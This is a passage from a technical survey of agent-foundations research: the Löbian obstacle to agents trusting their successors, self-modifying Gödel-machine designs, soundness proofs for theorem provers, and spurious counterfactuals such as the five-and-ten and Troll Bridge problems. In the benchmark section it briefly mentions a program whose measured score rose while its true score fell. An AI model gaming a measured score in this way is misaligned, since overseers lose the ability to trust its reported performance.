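Weaver changes what counts as permission to act. For the machine M with a theorem-proving assistant M', the first step is to let □φ permit any action that φ would permit. M can then rely on M' without reading its proofs. Since PA is sound, this never permits anything that true sentences wouldn't.

The rule still excludes cases that ought to be acceptable. M may prove "φ or □φ" without proving either half. Or it may prove that for every n, PA proves φ(n), but be unable to prove that φ(n) holds for every n. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff asked whether a better system could always make this last inference. Weaver shows that no consistent system containing PA can. Let φ(n) be "n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in PA". PA proves that each φ(n) has a proof, because either n doesn't encode a contradiction, which a calculation can verify, or it does, in which case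 PA is inconsistent and proves everything. A system that could infer from this that φ(n) holds for every n would prove its own consistency.

Erasing every □ from what M has proved can turn a theorem into a false statement, so checking whether the result permits the action is not a reliable test. For example, PA proves that if it proves its own consistency, it also proves a contradiction. Without the □s, this becomes "if PA is consistent, then a contradiction is true", which is false.

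Weaver's solution adds a predicate for "assertible", meaning that a perfect justification exists, which need not be a proof in any particular formal system. Write J(φ) for "φ is assertible". The most important axioms are φ → J(φ) and the principle that "for every n, φ(n)" is assertible exactly when every φ(n) is. The system omits the axiom J(φ) → φ and, for sentences that contain J, the rule that either a sentence or its negation must hold. Without these two principles, a sentence L equivalent to ¬J(L) causes no contradiction, because the system proves ¬L but can't prove ¬J(L).

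The system proves that all its theorems are assertible and that its own consistency is assertible. Weaver then adds a rule that whenever φ permits the agent to take an action, J(φ) does too. This rule covers all the cases above. For example, M can infer "φ or J(φ)" from "φ or □φ", and then infer J(φ) because φ implies J(φ).

Weaver proves that if the original arithmetic is sound, the extended system never proves that a false arithmetical sentence is assertible. Consistency of the original system doesn't guarantee this. If the original system is PA plus the false axiom that PA is inconsistent, the extended system proves that 0 = 1 is assertible, so the agent has permission to do anything.

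The agent can't distinguish these situations. All the axioms remain true if J(φ) holds for every sentence φ, so the agent can't even prove that 0 = 1 is not assertible. It acts on assertible sentences because its designers concluded from outside the system that this rule is safe and gave it to the agent.

Handing over control is harder still, because M has to approve every action that its successor might take. Weaver first suggests letting the successor think but not act, which turns it back into an assistant. For a successor that must act, he uses an infinite list of constants in which κ₁ = κ₂ + 1, κ₂ = κ₃ + 1, and so on. No ordinary natural numbers satisfy all these equations, but each proof uses only finitely many of them. The first agent acts if it proves that its action makes success assertible with κ₁ repetitions of "it is assertible that". The second agent uses κ₂ repetitions, and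 relying on its proof adds one more, giving κ₁ in total. Weaver calls this solution nonstandard and thinks the problem as stated is unlikely to have a standard one.

### Asking for the proof each time

All these repairs try to let A approve B before B has proved anything. Critics have asked why A should do that. B could instead send A a proof with each setting, and A could check it before moving the gates. A proof that A has checked establishes Safe(b) in PA, so A needs no self-trust. The same method could control self-modification, with a small checker that stays fixed while the rest of the system changes.

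This works, and for a dam it's probably the better design. It rejects some safe settings that have no proof, but so do all the other designs here. Its drawbacks are that B's proofs must be short enough for A to check in time, and that A must remain in place. A spacecraft that must react within seconds can't send each proof to Earth. A checker on board solves that problem, but B then can't replace that checker with a better one.

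The obstacle also returns if the agent has to justify a plan that depends on future checks. Suppose B wants to build C, whose settings will all go through the same checker. To prove that building C is safe, B has to prove that every setting the checker approves will be safe, which is line 2 of the table. Designers can avoid this by allowing, without a proof, any change that leaves the checker alone. The system is then safe if PA is sound and the checker works, but only the designers, reasoning from outside, can draw that conclusion. A general proof that the checker is sound needs stronger axioms than those used in the proofs it checks.

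### From the Gödel machine to benchmark tests

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is an agent that requires a proof before it changes its own code. It runs two programs side by side. One acts in the world, and the other searches for proofs from axioms that describe the machine's hardware, environment, goals and code. The machine can rewrite any of its code, including the proof search, as soon as it proves that making the change now has a higher expected utility than continuing to search. The proof has to account for the better changes that further searching might find.

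Some changes are easy to justify in this way. If a new sorting routine gives the same results in half the time, the machine can prove it from the two pieces of code. But if the new version will itself choose actions by proving that they are good, the machine generally needs to prove that the new version's theorems will be true in order to show that it will do better, so the Löbian obstacle applies. The machine can still change how it searches for proofs, but it can't justify the change by a general appeal to the soundness of its own axioms.

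The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps self-modification but drops the proofs. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (Yang, 2026) describes it as an archive of self-modified agents, selected by benchmark performance. Zhang and colleagues reported that its score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%.

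Benchmarks avoid the obstacle posed by Löb's theorem because they don't require an agent to trust its own proofs, but they support a much weaker conclusion than a proof would. Yang notes that benchmark gains alone don't establish safety, or improvement outside the tasks tested. For example, Moser and colleagues described a program with a time limit whose measured score rose while its true score fell. Yang's design, which he hasn't yet tested, accepts a change only if the new version does better on tasks hidden from it and passes a safety threshold. The agent controls neither the evaluator nor its own permissions.

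### Agents that maximise expected utility

Recent work on tiling has mostly given up the requirement that an agent prove its actions safe. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport build on this observation in *Understanding Trust* (2025), where an agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility and trusts another agent if it wouldn't prefer to modify that agent, given the chance.

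Their agents use updateless decision theory, under which an agent chooses the action it would have wanted to commit to before learning its situation. In the simplest version, the agent chooses its responses to all possible situations at once. If rewards depend only on what such an agent does and not on how it thinks, it has no reason to modify itself, since it could have chosen the same behaviour from the start. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because a single calculation determines all the choices, so no part of the agent has to trust another.

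Their main theorem concerns an agent that chooses its response to each situation separately, when it faces that situation. Suppose the agent could modify itself today so that it will be forced to open the gates on Friday. This is worth the same as opening the gates on Friday without the modification. The agent also knows that on Friday it will choose the action with the highest expected utility, using the same probabilities it uses today. So it expects to do at least as well without the modification, even though it doesn't know what it will choose.

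The theorem needs several strong assumptions. One rules out cases where the agent fails to coordinate its own choices. Suppose an agent chooses twice between a green button and a red one. Its memory is erased in between, but it knows which attempt it is making. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red on the other attempt, it does best to press red now, even though it would gain from a modification that forced it to press green both times. Another assumption is that each modification can change only one response.

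The most demanding assumption is that the agent expects its future choice to turn out at least as well as it would expect if it already knew the choice. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and concede that it almost violates the principle behind Vingean reflection. They present their results as sketches.

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* weakens this assumption. If the agent's estimate is too low by at most ε, and the other assumptions hold, its preference for a self-modification is at most ε. If the agent faces the same choices repeatedly and learns from the results, its average preference for self-modification tends to zero, though it may still have a strong preference in some rounds.

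The result requires either that the agent's responses in different situations are suitably independent, or that the agent keeps experimenting. An agent that experiments has to try every combination of responses infinitely often, though less and less frequently, and each combination must have the same average reward whenever the agent tries it. An agent in charge of a dam can't meet these conditions if one of the combinations destroys the dam. The proof also assumes that the agent and its successor share one set of probability estimates. How an agent could trust a successor that forms its own estimates is still an open question.

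## How proof systems are shown to be sound

An agent that acts on proofs relies on the program that checks them and on the logic that the program implements, and either can contain mistakes. *Towards self-verification of HOL Light* (Harrison, 2006) gives examples of both from HOL, a family of proof assistants for higher-order logic. Early versions had a faulty rule for defining new constants, which was a mistake in the logic. Other versions had the right rules, but the code sometimes confused two variables with the same name.

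A program implements a logic correctly if every φ it accepts has a proof in that logic. This is a claim about a particular piece of code, and a system can often prove it about a checker for its own logic. But verifying the code cannot establish that the logic is consistent. In the dam example, if B's checker is correct, A can infer □Safe(b) from "B's checker accepted Safe(b)", but not Safe(b) itself.

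### What a consistency proof is worth

By the second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system with enough arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. It can't even state its own soundness in a single sentence, because by Tarski's theorem it can't define truth for its whole language.

A system's proof of its own consistency would be poor evidence anyway, because, as *The Unprovability of Consistency* points out, an inconsistent system proves everything, including its own consistency. A stronger system may prove ZFC consistent, but someone who doubts ZFC has at least as much reason to doubt ZFC with extra axioms. David Hilbert had hoped to prove strong systems consistent in a weak one that nobody doubted, but if ZFC can't prove its own consistency, no weaker part of it can either.

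Logicians therefore usually prove *relative consistency*, which means that if system S is consistent, so is system T. Even a weak system can often prove this, because the proof only needs a method for turning any contradiction in T into a contradiction in S. Anyone who already trusts that S is consistent can then conclude that T is too.

Relative consistency doesn't show that T is sound. PA with the false axiom □⊥ is consistent relative to PA, but an agent that used it could act on a false belief. Consistency alone guarantees the truth only of Π1 conclusions, such as the one about the water level.

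### HOL Light with an axiom removed or added

In HOL Light, only a kernel of about 400 lines of code can create theorems. The rest of the program has to ask the kernel, so a mistake elsewhere can't produce a false theorem. Harrison set out to verify the kernel in HOL Light itself. Since HOL can't prove its own consistency, he proved two similar results:

- HOL proves that HOL without its axiom of infinity is consistent.
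- HOL with an extra axiom about sets proves that HOL is consistent.

Both proofs build a model, a collection of sets in which all the axioms are true. The axiom of infinity states that there are infinitely many basic objects. Without it, a model needs only one basic object and the two truth values. The functions between these form finite sets, as do the functions between those functions, and so on, so any infinite set is large enough to hold the whole hierarchy. With the axiom, the model needs the natural numbers, all sets of natural numbers, all sets of those sets, and so on. HOL can't prove that any one set is large enough to hold all of these, so Harrison's extra axiom states that one exists. Standard set theory proves this axiom. Apart from the size of the sets, the two proofs are almost identical.

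The weaker result is useful because almost all the implementation bugs in HOL systems had come from renaming variables, and such bugs lead to contradictions with or without the axiom of infinity. For example, a function might ignore its input x, a truth value, and return a fixed object that is also called x but has an unspecified type. If a user later sets that type to "truth value" and the code doesn't rename one of the variables, the function will return its input instead. Harrison proved that HOL Light's method of renaming avoids this.

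A bug in HOL Light could in principle have caused it to accept a false proof that HOL Light has no bugs. Harrison thinks it unlikely that a bug nobody had noticed in other proofs would appear in this one. HOL Light can also export its proofs to Isabelle/HOL, which implements a similar logic with very different code.

His verification left out the rules for new definitions, which had contained one of the early mistakes. It also used a simplified model of OCaml, the kernel's programming language. Real OCaml let programs alter text after creating it, which partly defeated the kernel's protection.

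### Provers verified down to machine code

In *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic*, Kumar, Arthan and colleagues extended Harrison's proof to the rules for definitions. They also produced a kernel in CakeML, a programming language with a verified compiler, and proved that the kernel follows the logic. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) also started from Harrison's work to build their successor-trust tool.

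Candle, a later version of HOL Light, has a soundness proof that covers the whole system. According to CakeML's *The Candle Interactive Theorem Prover*, every fact that Candle's machine code exports is valid in higher-order logic. The developers proved this in HOL4, whose logic is essentially the same as Candle's, so by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem the guarantee must rest on an assumption about large sets, like Harrison's.

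Milawa, another prover, has a weaker logic, which HOL4 can prove sound without such an assumption. In *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, Myreen and Davis proved in HOL4 that the logic is sound and that the 2,000 lines of Milawa's kernel follow it. They combined this with an earlier proof about the Lisp system that runs the kernel on an x86 processor, to show that Milawa prints only true theorems when run on this system. As with seL4, this assumes that the hardware behaves as its model predicts.

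Milawa also shows how a checker can hand over to a faster one that uses the same logic. It starts with a simple checker, A, which verifies that a more powerful checker, B, accepts only formulas that A could have accepted. B then verifies C, and so on. These proofs don't need self-trust statements, because they show only that if B accepts φ, then □φ. The agents in charge of the dam had to go further, from □φ to φ. For Milawa, the proof in HOL4 supplies that step from outside Milawa's own logic.

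### Coq and Lean

In the proof assistant Coq, now called Rocq, proofs are programs, and checking a proof means checking that the program has the right type. The MetaCoq project wrote a checker for Coq's logic in Coq and proved it correct, assuming *normalisation*, which means that simplifying any well-typed program ends after finitely many steps, whatever order the steps come in. The checker relies on this because it compares programs by simplifying them.

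Coq can't prove normalisation for its own logic because normalisation implies consistency. If a contradiction had a proof, simplifying it would produce a fully simplified proof of the contradiction, and checking the possible forms shows that no such proof exists. MetaCoq therefore assumes normalisation as an axiom. Its theorem establishes that the checker follows the rules, provided that normalisation holds for them.

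Lean has a similar logic. Nobody reported a soundness bug in Lean 3's kernel, but Lean 4 added features to make it faster, and these introduced some soundness bugs. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) describes a second checker for Lean 4, written in Lean. It runs 20% to 50% slower than the original and can check all of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. A second checker is useful even without a correctness proof, since a bug in one program may not be in the other.

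In 2024, the correctness proof for the Lean4Lean checker was still at an early stage. One obstacle was that the proof needs some form of *unique typing*, the claim that any two types of the same expression are equal according to Lean's rules. Carneiro had published a proof of unique typing, but one of its lemmas turned out to be wrong, so the claim became a conjecture again.

The mistake doesn't affect Carneiro's earlier proof that Lean's logic is consistent relative to ZFC plus axioms asserting the existence of certain large cardinals, called *inaccessible* cardinals. However, that proof was for Lean 3, and it doesn't apply directly to Lean 4 because of some of the newer version's features.

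### Willard's self-verifying systems

The second incompleteness theorem applies only to systems with enough arithmetic. Starting in 1993, Dan Willard built systems with slightly less, which can prove their own consistency (Willard 2020, *How the Law of Excluded Middle Pertains to the Second Incompleteness Theorem*). Each has an axiom that in effect states the system's own consistency. In a simple version, the axiom states that 0 = 1 cannot be proved from the other axioms together with the axiom itself.

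The diagonal lemma makes it easy to write a sentence asserting the consistency of the system that contains it as an axiom. Adding such a sentence to PA would make the system inconsistent, because it would then prove its own consistency. Willard avoids this by weakening the arithmetic. His systems prove that any two numbers have a sum, but not that they have a product. They can still express "x times y is z" and prove it for particular numbers.

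Products matter because they make numbers grow quickly. Starting from 2, doubling 20 times gives a number with 22 binary digits, while squaring 20 times gives one with more than a million. Gödel's argument depends on numbers that can encode descriptions of their own definitions. A million digits are more than enough to describe 20 squarings, but 22 digits are too few to describe 20 doublings. Willard offers this as an intuition for his much longer proof.

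The systems also use a restricted form of proof, the *semantic tableau*. To prove a statement, one assumes its negation and splits it into cases until each case contains a contradiction. The systems have no rule for combining a proof of φ with a proof of φ → ψ to get ψ. Adding "φ or not φ" as an axiom for every φ doesn't change which theorems follow from a given set of axioms, but it makes some proofs much shorter. Gödel's argument then applies again, and the system with its "I am consistent" axiom is inconsistent.

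These systems can still prove a lot. One version includes a translation of every Π1 theorem of PA, and PA proves that if PA is consistent, so is this version. According to *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results* (2011), such a system can prove that a form of multiplication with rounding, like a computer's floating-point arithmetic, always gives a result.

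Willard suggests that AI systems would work better if they had some knowledge of their own consistency. But here the designers put that knowledge in as an axiom, so it gives them no new reason to trust the system. Their reason to trust it is the relative consistency proof in PA. Giving up products also has a practical drawback, since the system can't prove that a program for multiplying two whole numbers always halts.

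It's also unclear whether an agent with such a system could approve a copy of itself to run the dam. The argument in PA+1 for approving an agent that uses PA requires PA to prove of each unsafe setting that it is unsafe. A system with only addition may be unable to prove that a number large enough to encode such a proof exists.

### Artemov's proof for each derivation

Sergei Artemov keeps all of PA and changes the statement to be proved. Let C(n) be the sentence "n does not encode a PA proof of a contradiction". The usual consistency statement is "for every x, C(x)". In *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency* (2024), Artemov instead takes consistency to be the infinite series C(0), C(1), C(2) and so on. He proves the series with a *selector proof*, which has two parts. The selector is a program that writes a PA proof of C(n) for any given n, and the verifier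 is a single PA proof that the selector always succeeds.

PA+ω is the system that combines all the PA+n. Any proof in PA+ω is finite, so it uses only the axioms of some PA+n. PA+ω has an axiom stating that PA+n is consistent, so the proof doesn't end in a contradiction. A program can find n and write out this argument for any proof, even though PA+ω can't prove the usual statement of its own consistency.

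For PA itself, the selector starts with a proof D and does the following:

1. It finds a number n that limits the complexity of the formulas in D.
2. It writes a formula Tr_n that defines truth for formulas up to that complexity. Tarski's theorem rules out a definition for all formulas at once, but not these partial ones.
3. It proves in PA that every axiom used in D is true according to Tr_n, and that every step of D leads from truths to truths.
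4. It proves that 0 = 1 is not true according to Tr_n, and concludes that D doesn't prove 0 = 1.

PA can prove that this procedure works for every D.

| Statement | In symbols | Does PA prove it? |
|---|---|---|
| a particular n doesn't encode a contradiction | C(n) | yes, by calculation |
| for every x, PA proves that x doesn't encode a contradiction | for every x, □C(x) | yes |
| no x encodes a contradiction | for every x, C(x) | no, if PA is consistent |

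The same gap appears in Goodstein's theorem. *Properties of Selector Proofs* (Gadsby, 2025) lists it among the statements that have selector proofs in PA. So although PA can't prove that the agent that computes Goodstein sequences cooperates with every opponent, it can prove that for each opponent there is a PA proof that the agent cooperates with it.

Artemov (2026) concludes in *Provability of Consistency* that PA proves its own consistency, and that logic therefore does not prevent AI systems from verifying themselves. He argues that the usual statement of consistency, "for every x, x does not encode a proof of a contradiction", asserts too much. In some models of PA, "every x" includes "nonstandard" numbers, which come after all of 0, 1, 2 and so on. Artemov argues that these numbers shouldn't matter to consistency because they can't encode real proofs.

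Chow (2019), in *Forward*, objects that this argument would disqualify almost any formula about numbers. His example is the claim that no three integers have cubes that add up to 42, which was an open problem at the time. If the claim were true but PA couldn't prove it, some model of PA would contain three nonstandard numbers whose cubes add up to 42. That wouldn't be a good reason to say the formula fails to express the claim.

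Heck (2019) argues in *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"* that the condition "for every x, □C(x)" is too easy to meet. Even a weak system can prove the corresponding statement about any system T that contains basic arithmetic, including PA with the added axiom 0 = 1. If x doesn't encode a contradiction in T, then T can prove this by calculation. If x does encode one, T is inconsistent, so it proves everything, including that x doesn't encode a contradiction.

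In a reply that Heck quotes, Artemov called this a misunderstanding, because his own proposal requires an explicit selector. But Heck's argument also gives an explicit selector, which Artemov called "gerrymandered" in 2026. He excludes it by requiring that the selector come from a genuine mathematical argument for consistency, as the selector that uses Tr_n does. He points out that logicians make the same kind of judgement when they reject Rosser's version of consistency. This is a fair reply, but it means that the formal proof in PA is not enough by itself. Much of the evidence comes from the informal argument, which persuades only someone who already accepts PA's axioms.

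A theorem in Gadsby's paper shows how little the formal part establishes. A system T has a selector proof that W is consistent exactly when T proves "if T is consistent, then W is consistent". Selector proofs of consistency are therefore relative consistency proofs. When T and W are both PA, this conditional is trivial. The theorem also implies that PA has no selector proof that PA+1 is consistent, since PA+1 could then prove its own consistency.

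This limits how much selector proofs can help A, the agent that wants to hand the dam's gates to B. If B sends a proof with each setting, A can check it as before, and need only read the last line to see that it doesn't prove a contradiction. Before B sends any proofs, A can prove that for each one B might send, PA proves that it doesn't end in a contradiction. But to conclude that none of B's proofs will end in one, A would need to trust PA's proofs in general, so the Löbian obstacle remains.

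The partial truth definitions are more useful to A because they let PA prove that any fixed, finite list of its own axioms is reliable. That is, for every formula φ, PA proves that if φ follows from the list, then φ is true. So if B uses only the first million axioms of PA, A can approve B in advance using PA alone, even for goals more complicated than keeping the water below a line. B probably loses little, because few practical proofs need more axioms. But B still can't approve an exact copy of itself or hand the gates back to A.

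## Agents that prove the consequences of their own choices

A program that controls a dam has to compare what happens if it opens the gates with what happens if it keeps them shut. But its code already determines which it will do, so one of these "ifs" describes something that can't happen. In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein call a logically impossible "if" like this a counterpossible, and argue that agents embedded in the world they reason about need a theory of counterpossibles.

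Ordinary logic is a poor substitute for such a theory because it counts "if X, then Y" as true whenever X is false. An agent that can prove it won't open the gates can therefore also prove that opening them would make everyone rich, and that opening them would drown everyone.

### Choosing by proof

*What a reduction of "could" could look like* (Slepnev, 2010) describes a simple agent that chooses by proof. The agent has its own code and the code of the world. It searches all proofs up to some length for theorems of the form "if A = a, then U = u", where A is its action and U is its payoff. Then it takes the action with the highest u.

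Slepnev's example is Newcomb's problem. A player can take either a closed box alone or both it and a second box that holds $1,000. A predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted that the player would take only that one. In Slepnev's version, the predictor runs the agent's code. PA proves from the world's program that taking only the closed box pays $1,000,000 and taking both pays $1,000, so the agent takes only the closed box.

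Conditionals with impossible antecedents do not harm this agent. If it found a proof that taking both boxes pays $5,000,000, it would take both and get $1,000, so PA would have proved something false. It might find a proof that taking one box pays nothing, but it would ignore that proof because it also has a proof that taking one box pays $1,000,000.

But the search must be long enough to include the ordinary proofs, and the world's program doesn't specify how long that is. *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (Slepnev, 2011) calls the limit a "magic constant". An agent would not need the limit if it stopped at the first result it found for each action, but it might then stop at the wrong result.

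### Five dollars or ten

In the five-and-ten problem, an agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and wants as much money as possible. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes an agent that gets this wrong. It searches for a proof of a sentence of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

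Let P be the sentence "if A = 5, then U = 5, and if A = 10, then U = 0". The agent may find a proof of P, although one would expect it not to.

| Line | PA proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □P → A = 5 | the agent's code: it finds the proof, and 5 is more than 0 |
| 2 | A = 5 → U = 5 | the world's code |
| 3 | A = 5 → A ≠ 10 | the agent takes only one bill |
| 4 | A = 5 → P | lines 2 and 3, since an "if" with a false condition is true |
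| 5 | □P → P | lines 1 and 4 |
| 6 | P | Löb's theorem |

So the agent finds a proof of P and takes the $5. P is then true, because the agent gets $5 and the claim about the $10 can't be false if the agent never takes it. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. PA's soundness doesn't prevent it, since P is true. The agent won't learn from experience either, because it never takes the $10 and sees what happens.

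Slepnev's *AI cooperation in practice* (2010) has an even simpler example of a proof that makes its own conclusion true. A program searches for a proof that it returns 1, returns 1 if it finds such a proof, and otherwise returns 0. The program returns 1, for the same reason that Henkin's sentence is provable.

The details of the search matter in line 1 of the derivation, because PA has to prove that if P has a proof, the agent will find it. This is easy if the agent has an oracle, an imaginary device that correctly answers whether PA proves a given statement. If the search is limited, the argument needs a high enough limit and a version of Löb's theorem for short proofs. Finding a proof of P must also lead the agent to take the $5, whatever else it finds. Demski and Garrabrant admit that they cheated slightly here, because their agent takes the $10 only by default.

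*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) removes this asymmetry. For each action, the paper's agent goes through the possible payoffs in a fixed order, asks an oracle whether PA proves that the action leads to that payoff, and records the first payoff that gets a yes. It then takes the action with the highest recorded payoff.

Suppose the agent first checks whether PA proves that taking the five pays $5, and first checks whether PA proves that taking the ten pays $0. If PA proved that the agent takes the five, it would also prove that the agent doesn't take the ten, and therefore that taking the ten pays $0. The agent would then record $0 for the ten and take the five. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that the agent takes the five. If the agent had checked $10 first for the ten, it would have taken the ten. The bad outcome depends on PA being able to prove facts about the order in which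 the agent checks the payoffs.

Looking at short proofs first is enough in a world this simple, since the ordinary proofs are very short. But Slepnev (2012), in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, points out that this may fail if the world runs a long computation before it pays the $10. The ordinary proof must then follow the computation, while the spurious proof can skip it because the agent never takes the $10, so the spurious proof may be shorter. If the long computation ends in a payment of $0 instead, the agent may make the right choice because of a spurious proof.

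### Acting against a proved prediction

In 2011, Vladimir Nesov came up with a repair now known as the chicken rule, or playing chicken with the universe. Slepnev's 2011 post combines it with an oracle:

1. If PA proves that the agent won't take some action, take that action at once.
2. Otherwise, find a payoff for each action that PA proves the action leads to.
3. Take the action with the highest payoff.

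If PA proved A ≠ 10 or A ≠ 5, the agent would, in step 1, take an action that PA had proved it wouldn't take. Since PA is sound, this can't happen, so PA proves neither statement. This also rules out the spurious proofs. If PA proved that taking the $10 pays nothing, then together with the ordinary proof that it pays $10, PA would prove A ≠ 10. So the agent finds only the ordinary proofs and takes the $10.

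The agent never carries out the threat in step 1, but the threat keeps PA from proving what the agent will do, much as Contrary keeps its checker from proving what Contrary will do. PA can't refute "I take the $5" or "I take the $10", so neither assumption lets PA prove every statement.

Benson-Tilsen shows that his agent can get the same protection by asking its questions in the right order. For each action, it should first ask about a payoff at least as high as any that is possible. If PA had proved that the agent avoids an action, that action would then look as good as possible, so the agent wouldn't reject it because of a spurious proof. He also proves that no other order guarantees that agents of this kind make the best choice under all possible payoffs.

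The chicken rule needs a sound system, not just a consistent one. Suppose the agent uses PA plus the false axiom that PA is inconsistent, and step 1 checks the $10 before the $5. This system proves that it proves everything, including A ≠ 10. It therefore proves that step 1 makes the agent take the $10, and hence that A ≠ 5. But the system is consistent, so it has no actual proof of A ≠ 10. Step 1 finds only the proof of A ≠ 5, and the agent takes the $5.

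The agent also can't prove that its own rule works. PA can't prove that it never proves A ≠ 10, just as it can't prove that "17 is even" has no proof. Proving that the agent takes the $10 requires a stronger system, such as PA+2.

Slepnev's agent is not a program, because no program can do the oracle's job. *Threatening to do the impossible: A solution to spurious counterfactuals* (2023) describes a version that can be written as a program. For each action, this agent searches proofs from shortest to longest until it finds one that gives the action's payoff. If it first finds a proof that it won't take the action, it takes that action. As long as PA is consistent and every action has a provable payoff, any proof that the agent avoids an action must be longer than the shortest proof of a payoff for that action. This rules out the most direct kind of spurious proof, but not every kind. Nesov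 replied that newer versions in provability logic don't need a separate chicken rule and can also work without an oracle.

The rule has drawn other complaints. Slepnev's agent gives up if PA can't prove a payoff for some action, which often happens in games where the players differ. Benson-Tilsen finds it unsatisfying that the agent deliberately sabotages its knowledge of itself. It's also unclear whether an agent that could edit its own code would keep the rule.

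One alternative is to make the agent slightly uncertain about what it will do, but Demski and Garrabrant explain why this often fails. Suppose a robot almost always takes the left path, and would take the right one only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It reasons that if it went right, it would be damaged and would probably do other harmful things. So although the uncertainty lets the robot consider what would happen if it went right, it reaches a bad answer and goes left even if the right path is better.

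Another method, exploration, forces the agent to try each action occasionally at random. The agent then learns the results of acting unpredictably, which may differ from the results of taking the same action as a policy. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its code. A rare, random theft might go unpunished because the interviewer couldn't have predicted it, but an applicant whose policy is to steal won't get the job.

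The chicken rule has a similar weakness. In the five-and-ten problem, PA proves that if the agent takes the $5, then PA+1 is inconsistent. An agent that considers taking the $5 is in effect considering a world in which something is wrong with its logic. This does no harm here because the $5 bill is still worth $5 in that world.

### Troll Bridge

Sam Eisenstat found a problem in which it does matter. His original version, in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, is purely mathematical. Demski (2019) retells it as a story in *Troll Bridge*. An agent can cross a bridge or wade through a stream. A troll under the bridge will blow it up if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent. Crossing safely is worth 10, wading 0, and being blown up −10.

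An agent crosses a bridge if PA proves that crossing is safe, and otherwise wades. The bridge is safe because PA is consistent. Let K be "the agent crosses" and E be "the bridge explodes".

| Line | PA proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | K → □(K → ¬E) | the agent's code |
| 2 | K → □K | if the agent has found its proof, PA can verify this and work out that the agent crosses |
| 3 | □(K → E) → (K → □¬K) | line 1, since crossing can't lead to both E and ¬E |
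| 4 | □(K → E) → (K → □⊥) | lines 2 and 3 |
| 5 | □(K → E) → (K → E) | the troll's rule |
| 6 | K → E | Löb's theorem |

PA proves that if the agent crosses, the bridge explodes. If PA also proved that crossing is safe, the agent would cross and PA would be inconsistent. PA does not prove this, so the agent wades and gets 0. A program that crossed without searching for a proof would get 10.

An agent that used PA+1 would cross this bridge, because its extra axiom states that PA is consistent. But a troll that checked PA+1 for contradictions instead would stop that agent in the same way.

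Demski objects that the agent is certain the bridge would explode if it crossed, when it ought to be unsure. He doesn't object to its decision to wade. An agent that acts only on proofs can't prove that its logic is consistent, so it can't prove that the bridge is safe.

In a second version, the decision itself looks wrong. The agent assigns probability 0 to anything its logic refutes. It follows the chicken rule, so if its probability of crossing is 0, it crosses. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected payoff, and wades if there is a tie. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule.

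Suppose the agent's logic proves that crossing leads to an explosion. The expected payoff of crossing is then −10, so the agent could cross only because of the chicken rule, and the bridge would explode. The logic therefore proves that if "crossing leads to an explosion" is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, the logic proves that crossing leads to an explosion. The agent therefore wades, no matter how unlikely it thinks a fault in its logic is. It would still wade if the payoff were −0.000001 for an explosion and 10 for a safe crossing.

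Experience may not help either. According to Demski, an agent that learns from both repeated crossings and proofs could cross safely for a long time, then find this argument and never cross again. He leaves out the proof of this claim. An ordinary reinforcement learner, which does no logical reasoning, keeps crossing if it starts out optimistic enough.

### What went wrong at the bridge

Some readers of Demski's post thought nothing had gone wrong. One of them put the agent's reasoning roughly like this: if I cross, I must have proved that crossing is a good idea, so I must have proved that I'm consistent, so I'm inconsistent, and the bridge will explode. Demski came to accept that this might be reasonable for an agent that acts only on proofs, but not for one that can take a calculated risk.

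He compares the second agent to a chess player who sees a way to win by putting their queen in danger. The player thinks that only bad players endanger their queen, and that a bad player would play the next few moves badly, so the move must be bad. It's reasonable to be suspicious of such moves in general, but the player shouldn't call this one bad on the grounds that they would play badly afterward, when their only reason to expect bad play is that they made the move.

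Another reader blamed the agent's code, because the argument fails for an agent that crosses by default. Demski replied that the troll can change its rule and blow up the bridge whenever the agent crosses by default. Others suggested that the agent stop thinking before it reaches the harmful proof. But the proof is short, so the agent may find it before deciding to stop, and an agent that stops too early will make other mistakes.

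Every line of the table is valid, and the conclusion is true because the agent never crosses, so the fault seems to lie in how the agent interprets "if". Eisenstat argues that the proof reasons backwards. The search for a proof would cause the agent to cross, but the argument starts from the crossing and infers what the search must have found. Someone who watched the agent step onto the bridge could reasonably infer that its logic was inconsistent, but the agent is still deciding and needs to work out what crossing would cause. One can answer that question in a causal diagram by cutting the links between an action and its causes, but Eisenstat notes that logic has no good equivalent yet.

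An agent could instead ask what would happen if a program that always crosses took its place. PA can't prove that this program is safe or that it would be blown up, so the agent could remain uncertain and weigh the risk. Benson-Tilsen considers this method for his own agent and agrees that it evaluates actions correctly when payoffs depend only on what the agent does. He decides against it because he wants to understand agents that can recognise copies of themselves by logical deduction. In Newcomb's problem, for instance, an agent that imagines replacing only itself, and not the copy that the predictor runs, will take both boxes.

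Demski proposed another answer in 2021, that an agent should learn from experience what its actions lead to, even where its logic implies otherwise. After crossing many similar bridges safely, it would expect to cross this one safely too. The agent's expectations would then no longer have to agree with everything it can prove about its own actions. Demski accepts this drawback and thinks any solution will need something like it, because an agent whose expectations always follow from its proofs will refuse to cross.

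## Cooperation through proof

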